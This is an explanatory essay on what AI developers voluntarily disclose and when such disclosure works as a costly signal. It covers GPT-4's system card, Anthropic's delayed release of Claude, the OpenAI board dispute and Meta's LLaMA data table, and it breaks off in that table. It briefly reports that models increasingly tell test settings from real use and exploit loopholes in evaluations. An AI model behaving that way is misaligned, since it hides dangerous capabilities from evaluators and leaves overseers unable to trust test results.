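# Voluntary disclosure by AI developers: what companies reveal about their models and when it works as a costly signal

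## What developers disclose, and when a disclosure is believed

The law mostly lets companies that release large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, decide how much to disclose about them. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the field to which more than a hundred experts contributed, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a policy on severe risks during 2025. They found that most such measures were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legal requirements. When a company chooses to publish its safety tests, outsiders can learn about the model from the results, and perhaps about the company from its decision to publish them.

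Developers hold three kinds of information that outsiders want. The first is training data: the text, code and images the model learned from, where the company got them, and whether it had permission. The second is performance, which companies mostly report as scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), along with speed and price. The third is whether the model has dangerous capabilities, meaning it could give serious help to someone planning a cyberattack or building a biological weapon, which companies test with dangerous-capability evaluations. Disclosing training data can lead copyright holders to sue, while publishing a high benchmark score attracts customers. Evidence of a dangerous capability may worry regulators but also impress customers.

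AI developers disclose most of this information in five types of document. A technical report resembles a research paper and describes how the company built the model and how well it performs. A model card briefly summarizes a model's uses, test results and limits. A system card is longer, can run to hundreds of pages, and covers capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A risk report gives the company's own estimate of how much danger its models pose and the argument for that estimate. The other documents mostly describe existing models, but a safety framework describes future conduct, so nobody can check on the day it is published whether the company will follow it.

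Regulators read these documents to decide whether to intervene, and customers to decide what to buy. Rivals look for technical hints and signs of how far ahead a competitor is. Academic researchers need to know what they are studying, and some have questioned whether commercial models with undisclosed training belong in scientific work. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, points out that most of these parties would gain if a developer could prove its good conduct. Developers want trust, governments want citizens to trust the services they use, and a competitor that knows others are taking precautions has less reason to cut corners to keep up.

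Openness also involves recurring trade-offs with security, intellectual property protection and misuse prevention. A detailed account of a company's systems and safeguards can help attackers find weaknesses. The training details that let researchers check a claim also let rivals copy the method. A description of how testers got dangerous help from a model can teach other people to do the same.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

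Any company can announce that it takes safety seriously. Economists call such a statement cheap talk because a company loses nothing by making it, even if it is false, so careful and careless companies will both make it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure other countries about its use of powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) give private diplomatic assurances as the standard example. They think such assurances provide only weak evidence, especially when the stakes are high.

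Cheap talk works well enough between parties who want the same thing. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) illustrates this with a coin toss. A sender sees how the coin landed and sends one of two messages to a receiver, who has to guess the result. If both are rewarded for a correct guess, they will settle on a shared code by trial and error, and the sender has no reason to lie. In AI disclosure, the sender is the developer and the receiver is a regulator, rival, customer or researcher whose interests only partly overlap with the developer's. A careless developer gains from a reputation for care just as a careful one does, and sometimes gains more.

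If receivers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, the careful ones suffer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the scientific background to that year's Nobel prize in economics, describes George Akerlof's original analysis of this mechanism, in which sellers of low-quality cars may crowd out all other sellers when buyers have imperfect information. If customers pay the same price for AI from careful and careless developers, developers have no commercial reason to spend money on care.

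Michael Spence, who shared the prize, offered one solution. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot see how able an applicant is. Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, later noted that differences in ability are often not evident even soon after the worker starts. The employer can, however, see that applicants differ in education. In the version of the model that Kurlat and Scheuer summarise, education adds nothing to a worker's output, but it can still inform the employer because less productive workers find it more costly to acquire. If only able workers find a degree worth getting, the employer can infer that an applicant who has one is able.

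The same logic applies to a developer and its safety tests. Suppose that regulators and customers trust any company that publishes a full set of test results, and that this trust is worth 5 units to the company. A careful company has already run the tests and has little to hide, so publishing costs it 2. A careless company would have to run them from scratch, delay its release and publish bad results, at a total cost of 7. The careful company publishes and gains 5 − 2 = 3. The careless company would end up with 5 − 7 = −2, so it stays silent and gets 0. This outcome is *separating*, meaning that companies of different kinds act differently, so regulators and customers are right to trust those that publish.

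Now suppose the careless company's cost falls to 3, perhaps because it can buy a ready-made set of easy tests. Publishing brings it 5 − 3 = 2, so it publishes too. This outcome, in which both kinds of company do the same thing, is called *pooling*. A receiver who sees published results learns nothing from them about the company's care.

Receivers may eventually notice and discount what they read. Suppose they scale their trust to the share of publishing companies that are careful. If four companies in five are careful, trust is worth 4, and a careless company still gains 1 by publishing, so pooling persists. If only half are careful and everyone publishes, trust is worth 2.5, which is less than the careless company's cost of 3. Some careless companies would then stop publishing, until 60% of those still publishing were careful and trust was worth exactly 3, at which point publication would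 be weak evidence of care.

Receivers could also demand more testing. If twice as much testing costs every company twice as much, the careful developer pays 4 and still comes out 1 ahead, while the careless one would have to pay 6 and stays out. That restores the signal, but the careful developer now spends twice as much to send it, which uses up most of what it gains from being trusted.

The difference between the two companies' costs matters more than the size of either cost. If publication cost both companies 4, both would publish, at considerable expense, and receivers would learn nothing. If it cost the careful company 6, neither would publish. A system card that took a large team several months to write may still fail as a costly signal if a careless rival with the same budget could also have written one.

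The benefits of trust can also differ. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state gains more from a reputation for restraint than a restrained state does, because the reputation gives it time to reach a point where nobody can stop it. It will therefore match any up-front expense that the restrained state would bear. In the example above, if trust were worth 8 to the careless company because it had more to hide from inspectors, it would publish even at the original cost of 7. The argument applies only partly to companies, because Patell and Guest have in mind a state that could escape all later punishment, whereas a company still has to face courts and future customers.

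### Unravelling, and why some companies stay silent

Spence's applicants cannot show their ability directly, but some of what a developer knows is easier to demonstrate. If the company publishes a benchmark score together with the test and the method, others can rerun the test. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that, in theory, nearly every company will disclose information that it can withhold but cannot falsify, provided disclosure is free. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) reviews the later work on these "persuasion games", in which sellers use verifiable information to influence buyers.

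The argument is called unravelling. Smith explains it with students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and at first only students with 3.8 or more reveal theirs. An employer will guess that a student who doesn't reveal has the average of the rest, 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then do better by revealing their grades. Once they do, the employer's guess for the remaining students falls to 2.45, and those above 2.45 reveal theirs too. This continues until only a student with 2.0 is left, who does equally well either way. Applied to AI, the argument implies that a company that withholds its test results has bad ones, and that regulators need not require publication because companies will publish to avoid the market's suspicion.

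That conclusion holds only if the receiver knows that the company has the information, the company cannot fake it, and disclosure costs nothing. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model drops the third condition. Disclosure can cost a company money by helping its competitors. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) defines proprietary information as information whose release lowers the present value of the firm's future cash flows. An efficient training method is a likely example.

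In Smith's presentation of the model, a company knows its own quality *x*, and receivers value it at their best estimate of *x*. If the company discloses, it gets *x* minus a fixed cost *c*. If it stays silent, it gets whatever receivers think a silent company is worth on average. Better companies have more to gain from disclosure, so there is a threshold *T*: companies above it disclose and companies below it do not. A company exactly at the threshold must be indifferent, which gives

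T − c = E[x | x ≤ T].

The left side is what the threshold company gets by disclosing. The right side is the average quality of companies at or below the threshold, which is what the threshold company gets by staying silent. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average below *T* is *T*/2. The condition becomes *T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*.

| Cost of disclosing (c) | Companies that stay silent | Receivers' estimate of a silent company |
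|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, except the very worst | 0 |
| 10 | those below 20 | 10 |
| 30 | those below 60 | 30 |
| 50 or more | all of them | 50 |

With a cost of 10, a company of quality 15 would net 5 by disclosing and gets 10 by staying silent. With a cost of 30, even a company of quality 55, which is better than average, stays silent because it would net 25 by disclosing and gets 30 otherwise. Outsiders give it the same estimate as a silent company of quality 5. Silence at that cost still suggests somewhat lower quality, since silent companies average 30 and all companies average 50. But an outsider can no longer tell whether a silent company has poor results or has decent results and a secret to protect. An outsider who does not know *c* can infer even less, because silence is much stronger evidence of poor quality at a cost of 10 than at a cost of 30.

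Receivers' estimates average 50 across all companies whether or not anyone discloses, so companies as a group gain nothing in return for the cost of disclosing. At a cost of 10, four companies in five disclose, and the average loss across all companies is 8. Smith notes that a company would therefore prefer to commit in advance never to disclose, if it could. The public's interest is different because, when the cost is proprietary, part of what the company loses may be useful knowledge that someone else gains.

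Ronald Dye had already relaxed another of the three conditions in 1985. In Dye's model, a company may not have the information, and if so it cannot prove that. A company with bad results can then hide among those that have no results. On the same scale from 0 to 100, if disclosure is free and there is a one-in-ten chance that a company never ran the test, companies that did run it stay silent when they score below about 24. If the chance is one in two, the threshold rises to about 41. This matters a good deal for dangerous capabilities, because tests for them are expensive and not every developer runs them. If a system card contains no biological-weapons evaluation, the developer may have hidden a bad result or never run the test. A missing test is hardly reassuring, but it calls for a different response than a bad result.

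Verrecchia assumes the same disclosure cost for every company, which is unrealistic. Later models derive the cost from what competitors do with the information. According to Smith, the main question is whether good news for one firm is good or bad news for its rivals. If a firm reveals a private advantage that leads rivals to scale back, it profits twice from the disclosure and unravelling returns. If it reveals that the whole market is richer than people thought, rivals expand, so the firm has reason to keep quiet. News about an AI model can have both effects. A high score may discourage a weak competitor but show a strong one that a method works and is worth chasing. When a rival speeds up its own research after learning about a competitor, the response is called pursuit, and a formal model published in 2026 examines whether safety warnings trigger it.

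Smith also describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which an outside party can harm the disclosing firm and is more likely to do so the better the firm's news. In some equilibria, only firms with middling news disclose it, because those with the worst news have nothing good to report and those with the best fear the outside party's reaction. A developer whose model is unusually good at hacking could face a similar choice if a regulator would respond to full disclosure with restrictions.

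These models assume that a company cares only about what receivers think of it now, but real managers disclose more bad news than the models predict. Smith suggests several reasons: a reputation for being forthcoming, fear of lawsuits over late disclosure, and effects on future competition. The puzzle is sharper for AI, because a finding that a model has dangerous capabilities is bad news about its safety, yet companies have voluntarily published such findings. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons.

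### Four ways to pay for a signal

Spence's theory requires that a signal cost some senders more than others, but it doesn't specify when they incur the cost. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), addressed that question for governments and AI companies. It sorts costly signals into four kinds, using a scheme that Quek (2020) developed for international relations in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. Earlier scholars had recognised two kinds, sunk costs and tied hands. Quek noticed that these differ both in whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining these two distinctions gives the four kinds.

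| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | An AI disclosure of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A safety framework with a public promise to withhold any model that crosses a stated danger threshold |
| Sunk | Now | No | Publishing the results of outside safety tests that the company has already paid for |
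| Installment | Later | No | A commitment to produce a full system card for every future model |
| Reducible | Now | Yes: the sender can earn some of it back | Making a model's internal workings easier to inspect, and publishing the tools |

Quek's example for the last row is a state that builds bomb shelters. The shelters cost money at once but reduce the damage if war comes, so a state that means to fight recovers part of the cost. CSET's AI example is investment in more interpretable models. A developer that intends to study and correct its models recovers some of the money through easier repairs, while one that only wants publicity does not. The net cost is therefore higher for the insincere sender, as Spence's argument requires.

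Few real disclosures fit in a single row of the table. Quek observes that when the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. A developer that opens its models to an outside auditor likewise pays for the first review at once and for staff time and access in each later one. Announcing the review beforehand incurs neither cost, because the company has only promised to spend money until the auditor starts work.

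Quek ran controlled experiments on how much each kind of cost adds to a threat's credibility. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made threats more credible only when the costs were high. Reducible costs helped even when they were low, and helped more when they were higher. The experiments concerned threats between states, so the results may not carry over to customers reading a model card, but they suggest that a modest, visible effort at transparency will often not make a company more credible.

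A company can also stop keeping a promise to disclose. Quek separates installment costs that the sender cannot escape from those it can stop incurring, and finds that the escapable kind usually needs a tied-hands commitment to support it. A promise to publish a system card for every model carries an escapable cost, because the company can stop publishing them. The promise's credibility therefore depends on what would happen to the company if it stopped. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a government for breaking its word to a foreign adversary. Similarly, a company's customers may not notice a missing safety report, or may like the new model too much to care. A framework that the company can rewrite whenever it chooses is only a weak tied-hands commitment.

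Patell and Guest raise another difficulty, which they call type shift. In models of signalling, the sender's character usually stays fixed. But a state's decision-makers and their aims change, and so do those of a company under new management or heavier pressure from investors. A sunk cost incurred in 2023 may have been good evidence about the developer at the time, but the developer may since have changed. Patell and Guest find reducible costs among the more promising of the four kinds of cost, partly because these give the sender a material reason to keep its word later. For example, they suggest escrow, where the sender deposits assets that it loses if it breaks the commitment, though no common form of AI disclosure works this way.

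CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that carry a penalty if the sender backs down. Taken literally, this definition covers tied hands but excludes sunk costs, which the sender can't recover whether or not it backs down. The four categories also describe when money or reputation is at stake, but don't consider which senders could bear the loss. An expensive test laboratory, for example, is a sunk cost both for a careful company and for a careless one with rich investors. When CSET applied its scheme to language models, it compared the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4 with the delayed release of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In neither case does the category of cost answer Spence's question of whether a less careful company would have found it harder to do the same.

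### Signals that are easy to fake

Rosenstock instead asks how hard it is to send a false signal successfully. At one extreme, a Thomson's gazelle that sees a predator will often leap high into the air, which shows that it is agile and hard to catch. A slow gazelle cannot make this leap. At the other extreme, poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs can evolve the same colours and gain the same protection. Each one that does so makes the warning less reliable.

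A statement of AI ethics principles is a relatively weak signal. Rosenstock argues that even a sincere statement can be useless as a guide to what the company will do, because sincerity does not bind the company when its commercial interests change. A working model that outsiders can test is a stronger signal. A company cannot fake a high score on questions it has never seen, as long as somebody else asks them.

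Rosenstock treats a signal's cost and the difficulty of faking it as two ways of describing the same thing. One can say that a weak gazelle cannot leap, or that leaping would be ruinously costly for it. The choice makes little difference, because either way the honest sender can produce the signal and the dishonest one cannot. In a model that Rosenstock built with Cailin O'Connor, players who have broken off cooperation can apologise, and cooperation survives false apologisers if apology is either costly or hard to fake. The result depends on players dealing repeatedly with the same partners, and on some of them being willing to accept an apology in the first place. Large AI companies face the same regulators and business customers year after year, but a new company with one model to sell has less to lose.

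Much misleading disclosure contains no false statement. A company can report a benchmark on which its model does well and leave out a related one on which it does badly. Readers usually assume that a speaker has told them what matters, so they guess favourably about what is missing. Rosenstock observes that people accept such omissions from businesses as normal and seldom call them deception. Milgrom's review opens with a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one furnace costs less over its lifetime than *some* competing furnaces. AI companies publish similar charts, and readers have to look for the missing competitors and tests.

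A specific false claim can lose a company customers if it is exposed, but vague wording also lets a company gradually cut back on testing without saying anything false. "Extensive safety testing" can mean two months of work by outside specialists or an afternoon with an automated script.

Even an honest measure tends to become less informative once it brings rewards. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, and the story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found a similar problem in the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4. Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to steer the rest of the training. The card does not state a stopping rule, but nostalgebraist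 infers that the company would in effect continue until enough of the tests came out well and then release that version. This procedure guarantees that the released model passes most of its tests, so passing them is weaker evidence that the model would behave well on a test that nobody had used to train it. The objection is weaker when a developer keeps some tests back until the end.

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and that they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A careful, honest developer can therefore publish a result that finds no dangerous capabilities and be wrong. Its willingness to publish may still be good evidence about the developer, but it is poorer evidence about the model.

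Rosenstock's preferred remedy is to use many measures from many sources, which are harder to game than a single measure. The sources need to be actually independent. Rosenstock also warns that developers can gain unearned credibility by passing their claims through academic or government channels, where readers expect disinterested inquiry. Outside reviewers often depend on the firm they are reviewing for access and data, because so much of the expertise is inside the companies.

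### Intentions and capabilities

The examples so far have mostly concerned whether a company intends to take care, by testing thoroughly, holding back a dangerous model and keeping its promises. A developer can also signal its model's capability, which outsiders can often verify by using the model. Because outsiders cannot observe intentions directly, they can at best look for conduct that a company with other intentions would have avoided.

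One document can signal both intention and capability. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes a case from April 2026, when Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The card signalled intention because it accompanied a decision to forgo sales, and capability because it presented the model as unusually powerful. A sceptic may suspect that Anthropic announced its restraint in order to advertise the model's power, and the text of the card alone cannot settle the matter. The evidence has to come from what Anthropic gave up by holding the model back, and from whether a company without such a model, or without such scruples, could have made the same announcement.

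The two signals also reach different people. A regulator may read a danger warning as candour, while a rival may read it as proof that a certain level of capability is achievable. A company cannot publish the warning for regulators without rivals seeing it too. CSET cautions that commercial actors may weigh the costs of signals differently from governments, and that some signals are unintended. For example, a firm that delays a model because its computers are overloaded may look prudent, and one that omits a safety report because it missed a deadline may seem to be hiding something.

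Developers have some control over who sees what. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that they can choose whether to "conceal or reveal" a capability, how to reveal it, and through which channels. A company can publish a conclusion and show the supporting evidence only to a government institute or an auditor, which keeps the technical details from rivals and from people who would misuse them. Customers and researchers then have to rely on the auditor's judgment, and they need some way of knowing whether the auditor saw enough evidence to form one.

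## GPT-4's system card and Claude's delayed release, 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that accepts images as well as text, along with a technical report and a system card. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's results on more than 30 exams and coding tests written for people. On a simulated American bar exam GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10%. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and the best earlier system scored 75.2%. OpenAI also included weak results that did not help sell the model. GPT-4 ranked below the fifth percentile on the programming-contest site Codeforces and solved only 3 of 45 hard problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews.

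OpenAI used the system card to describe the risks it foresaw, including bias, disinformation, over-reliance, loss of privacy, cyberattacks and weapons proliferation. It also explained what it had done about them, such as asking specialists in these fields to try to make the model misbehave.

OpenAI disclosed much less about how it had built GPT-4. It said that the model was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned using human feedback. It withheld the model's size, the hardware and computing power used, how the dataset was constructed, and the training method. It had been more open about GPT-3 in 2020. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), a survey of systems that combine text and images, reports that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but lists GPT-4's details as unknown.

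OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding these details: "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Competition is an example of the proprietary cost described earlier, which careful and careless companies both face. The safety reason is harder to assess, because training details might help someone else build a dangerous model, but a company that cared only about its lead would have said the same thing. OpenAI applied both reasons to everything on the list, so outsiders could not tell which reason explained which omission. For example, knowing which websites OpenAI had copied would be little help to someone planning a cyberattack, but it would interest rivals and copyright holders. OpenAI said it planned to give more technical details to third parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness, but it did not name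 them or set a date.

On one subject OpenAI published a striking result and hid the quantity behind it. It had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by fitting the equation

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

to smaller models, where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power used in training and *c* is a floor that no amount of computing can remove. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, yet the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI's chart of the result gives computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's. A rival could therefore learn that bigger models were still improving on schedule, which is useful to know before paying for one, but not how big GPT-4 was.

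The omissions also made some published results harder to check. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's training data included a minority of the exam questions. The company reran each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. The procedure was careful, but nobody outside the company could repeat it without the training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, an item-by-item assessment of the company's disclosures, gave OpenAI credit for describing how it filtered harmful data but not for data augmentation (additions such as synthetic text), because OpenAI had not said whether it used any.

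Despite these gaps, other companies took up the format. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), GPT-4 set an influential precedent for the industry by presenting benchmark scores, safety disclosures and admitted limitations together. This probably helped readers, but once most developers publish such documents, having one does little to distinguish a careful developer.

### How CSET compared the two companies

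*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 CSET paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, treated GPT-4's system card and Claude's delay as examples of AI companies doing more than talking about safety. Anthropic had held Claude back until another company released something similarly capable.

The card took staff time and outside experts' time, and it put OpenAI's reputation at some risk by giving journalists and regulators a list of its product's failings. The three authors found that researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks received the card well, but that it did less to convince people that OpenAI was committed to safety in general. The authors blamed the company's other conduct, above all the release of ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a low-key "research preview". It was built on GPT-3.5, which customers were already using, and this is presumably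 why OpenAI saw no need for equally detailed safety testing. ChatGPT's popularity alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster.

OpenAI had named this danger in the card, where it said it was particularly concerned about races between developers and the lower safety standards they might bring. It had considered announcing GPT-4 more quietly, but ChatGPT's quiet launch had not prevented a race. CSET also mentioned complaints about copyright, about the working conditions of the people who labelled OpenAI's data, and about "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safety controls.

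*Decoding Intentions* judged Anthropic's delay of Claude a more successful signal than GPT-4's system card. Anthropic gave up possible revenue to avoid setting off the kind of rush that followed ChatGPT. In the paper's view, it did so to encourage better industry norms, not to win a larger market share later. The paper called the lost revenue an installment cost because it builds up for as long as the company waits and the company cannot recover it.

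The label fits imperfectly. Anthropic could have ended the delay at any time, so this was an escapable installment cost. Quek found that such costs usually need a public commitment to support them, and Anthropic made none when it decided to wait. It could also hope to recover some of the money, since a reputation for restraint might attract safety-minded employees and investors.

The system card is also hard to classify. A table of examples in the CSET report, which the blogger akito-fujita (2023) translated into Japanese in *Decoding Intentions*, lists transparency about training data, performance and dangerous capabilities as tying hands, and publishing internal audit results as a reducible cost. GPT-4's card contained some of both, and much of its cost was already sunk when OpenAI published it.

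### Whether a careless company could have copied them

A careless company with OpenAI's budget could have hired similar experts and described similar risks. Making the model safer would have been harder, and users could test whether OpenAI had done so by trying to jailbreak GPT-4. The system card was therefore most informative where outsiders could compare it with the model's behaviour, and the jailbreaks they found counted against OpenAI. The company had also released ChatGPT without a comparable document, so publishing one for GPT-4 was weak evidence of a settled policy of disclosure.

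Claude's delay would have been harder for a careless company to copy, provided that Anthropic had a product it could sell. Waiting means losing sales, but a company that worries about a race gets a slower race in return, so its net cost is lower than that of a company that cares only about sales. Spence's theory requires this difference. But a developer whose chatbot isn't ready loses no sales by waiting and can later describe the wait as restraint.

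In a podcast interview reported by NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT, and chose not to release it for fear that it would "kick off an arms race". He added that a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were. If so, a few rivals could observe the delay at the time, while customers and most regulators had to rely on Anthropic's later account. Some observers suspect that news of Claude reached OpenAI and encouraged it to hurry ChatGPT out. This is conjecture, but if it's true, the delay did not restrain OpenAI, the competitor that mattered most.

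The size of the sacrifice is also uncertain. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports Amodei's view that the decision lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. That may well be right in hindsight, but what a signal reveals about the sender depends on how much the sender expected to lose when it acted. In mid-2022 nobody had shown that a chatbot could attract a huge audience, and even OpenAI expected little from ChatGPT. Anthropic probably thought it was giving up much less than it did.

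Ordinary commercial reasons could explain some of the wait too. A young company may lack the computers to serve many customers, or the staff to turn a research model into a product. Fear of starting a race is a good explanation for holding Claude back until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but a weaker one for the months between then and Claude's release in March 2023. Amodei's account may still be true, but CSET's *Decoding Intentions* credited Anthropic with a motive that outsiders could do little to check, whereas anyone could read OpenAI's card and try the model.

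### Altman's reaction

CSET wrote the paper for policymakers. Its director, Dewey Murdick, told Axios (2023) that the paper was mainly about governments and that "the jury is still out" on how well companies' signals were working. But Toner also sat on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, read the paper as criticism. The New York Times obtained an email in which Altman reprimanded Toner for it, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*. The timing was awkward for OpenAI because the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, was investigating the data the company had used to build its products.

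Toner later said that after the paper came out, Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She did not present this as the sole cause of his dismissal in November 2023. The directors accused Altman of withholding information for years and were already seriously discussing whether to fire him, and Toner has said that the press overplayed the paper's importance. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment.

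Other evidence supports parts of this account. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a report in The New Yorker, based on an unnamed source, that Altman set directors against one another to remove Toner. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023), Altman offered during negotiations over his return to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Altman had falsely told a fellow director that McCauley meant to remove Toner. It also lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led to the firing, so the board had concerns about how OpenAI handled the model whose system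 card researchers had welcomed.

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used testimony from the former directors and executives to attack Altman's credibility. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a commercial company, not the quarrel over the paper.

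The episode suggests that companies follow third parties' interpretations of their disclosures at least as closely as the intended audience does. A regulator can read in an outside comparison that a rival's conduct is more convincing, and a company can't correct that by adding pages to its own system card. This comparison was particularly awkward because it came from a director, who had access that ordinary researchers lack and an apparent interest in the company's success.

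Employees have similar access, but Hetzner describes OpenAI exit agreements under which departing staff who criticised the company could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, gave up his equity to avoid being bound by the agreement. This was a costly signal in Spence's sense, because someone with no criticism to make would have had little reason to give up equity for the freedom to criticise. Altman said the clause should never have been in the documents and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity.

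### When the company or its power changes

CSET's paper assessed what the two companies had done by 2023. Patell and Guest give two reasons why past conduct may be weak evidence of later conduct. One is type shift, the change of aims or decision-makers mentioned earlier. The other is *power shift*, in which a commitment that holds under today's incentives may fail once the sender becomes much more powerful. Both can also arise in a company, though in milder forms than between rival states.

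A simple condition shows how they differ. Suppose a company would gain *g* by breaking a commitment, outsiders would then impose a penalty *p*, and its leaders place a value *s* on keeping their word. The company keeps the commitment as long as

g < p + s.

If *g* is 5, *p* is 4 and *s* is 3, the company keeps its commitment, because *p* and *s* together exceed *g*. A power shift raises *g*. If a new model makes breaking the commitment worth 12, the same leaders will break it, even though their scruples haven't changed. Greater power may also lower *p*, because customers who depend on the company find it harder to leave. A type shift lowers *s*. If new managers place no value on the promise, they will break it even when *g* is still 5.

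This condition does not include money that the company has already spent or must pay whatever it does, which is why Patell and Guest distrust installment costs as well as sunk costs. If CSET was right to call Claude's delay an installment cost, the revenue Anthropic gave up in 2022 did not restrain the company afterwards. The delay was at best evidence about *s* at the time.

OpenAI's board is a clear example of a commitment that stopped binding the company as it grew. Altman had often cited the board's power to fire him as a reason for governments to trust OpenAI, and Murdick described this to Axios as a costly signal. When the board used that power, staff threatened to leave en masse, and Altman returned within days to a board that kept only one of the four directors who had fired him. The directors had formal control of the company, but they could not risk losing its employees. The company's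 aims may also have changed. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had jointly led the team working on control of highly intelligent AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team. Anyone who had taken the 2023 system card as evidence of the company's priorities now had good reason to reconsider.

Anthropic's later releases are harder to interpret, partly because people disagree about what it had promised. Some who spoke to its leaders early on came away believing that it would build powerful models for safety research but let others release the most capable ones first. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic AI made the right call* summarized the resulting dispute. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had said that Amodei promised not to "meaningfully advance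 the frontier", and others remembered senior staff giving a similar impression, but nobody could produce a quotation. The commenter did not think Anthropic had violated its deployment commitments. An unwritten private assurance is cheap talk, and its *p* in the condition above is close to zero because outsiders cannot agree on whether the company broke it.

In early 2026, Anthropic also relaxed a written policy by narrowing the conditions under which it would delay a model that might pose catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Anthropic had been willing to delay a release on its own in 2022. When it released its Fable model in 2026, however, it indicated that it would not pause alone and that any slowdown would need worldwide coordination, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts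 it*. It argued that the "least cautious" developers could otherwise catch up.

This looks like type shift, but a company whose aims hadn't changed might also have acted differently in the two situations. In 2022, by Amodei's account, few companies had such a model and the public had not seen one, so waiting might have prevented a race. By 2026 the race was well under way, and a company that stopped might only have lost its place in it. Anthropic also withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which doesn't fit a steady weakening of restraint. Outsiders would find this explanation hard to judge, because a company that had stopped caring about safety could make the same argument about its less cautious rivals.

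Readers of the GPT-4 report could wonder which of OpenAI's two reasons mattered more, and Fable's safeguards raise a similar question about Anthropic's motives. Anthropic limited the model's help with developing advanced language models, citing the danger of accelerated development. Critics suggested that it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic initially planned to hide the limits, so that users would not know when Fable had refused a request and passed it to a weaker model.

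Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy can reduce the problem of type shift between states, because each contact gives new evidence of the other side's aims. An AI developer could similarly let outsiders check its conduct with each new model, since they can't learn much about the people now in charge from a 2023 system card or a 2022 delay.

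## Training data: Meta's LLaMA paper and the lawsuits that followed

In February 2023, Meta's paper *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) listed every source of text used to train a family of language models of the same name, along with each source's share of the total. The larger models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. A month later, OpenAI released GPT-4 and withheld the details of its dataset.

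| Source | Size on disk | Times the model read it | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonCrawl (an archive of web pages) | 3.3 TB | 1.10 | 67.0% |
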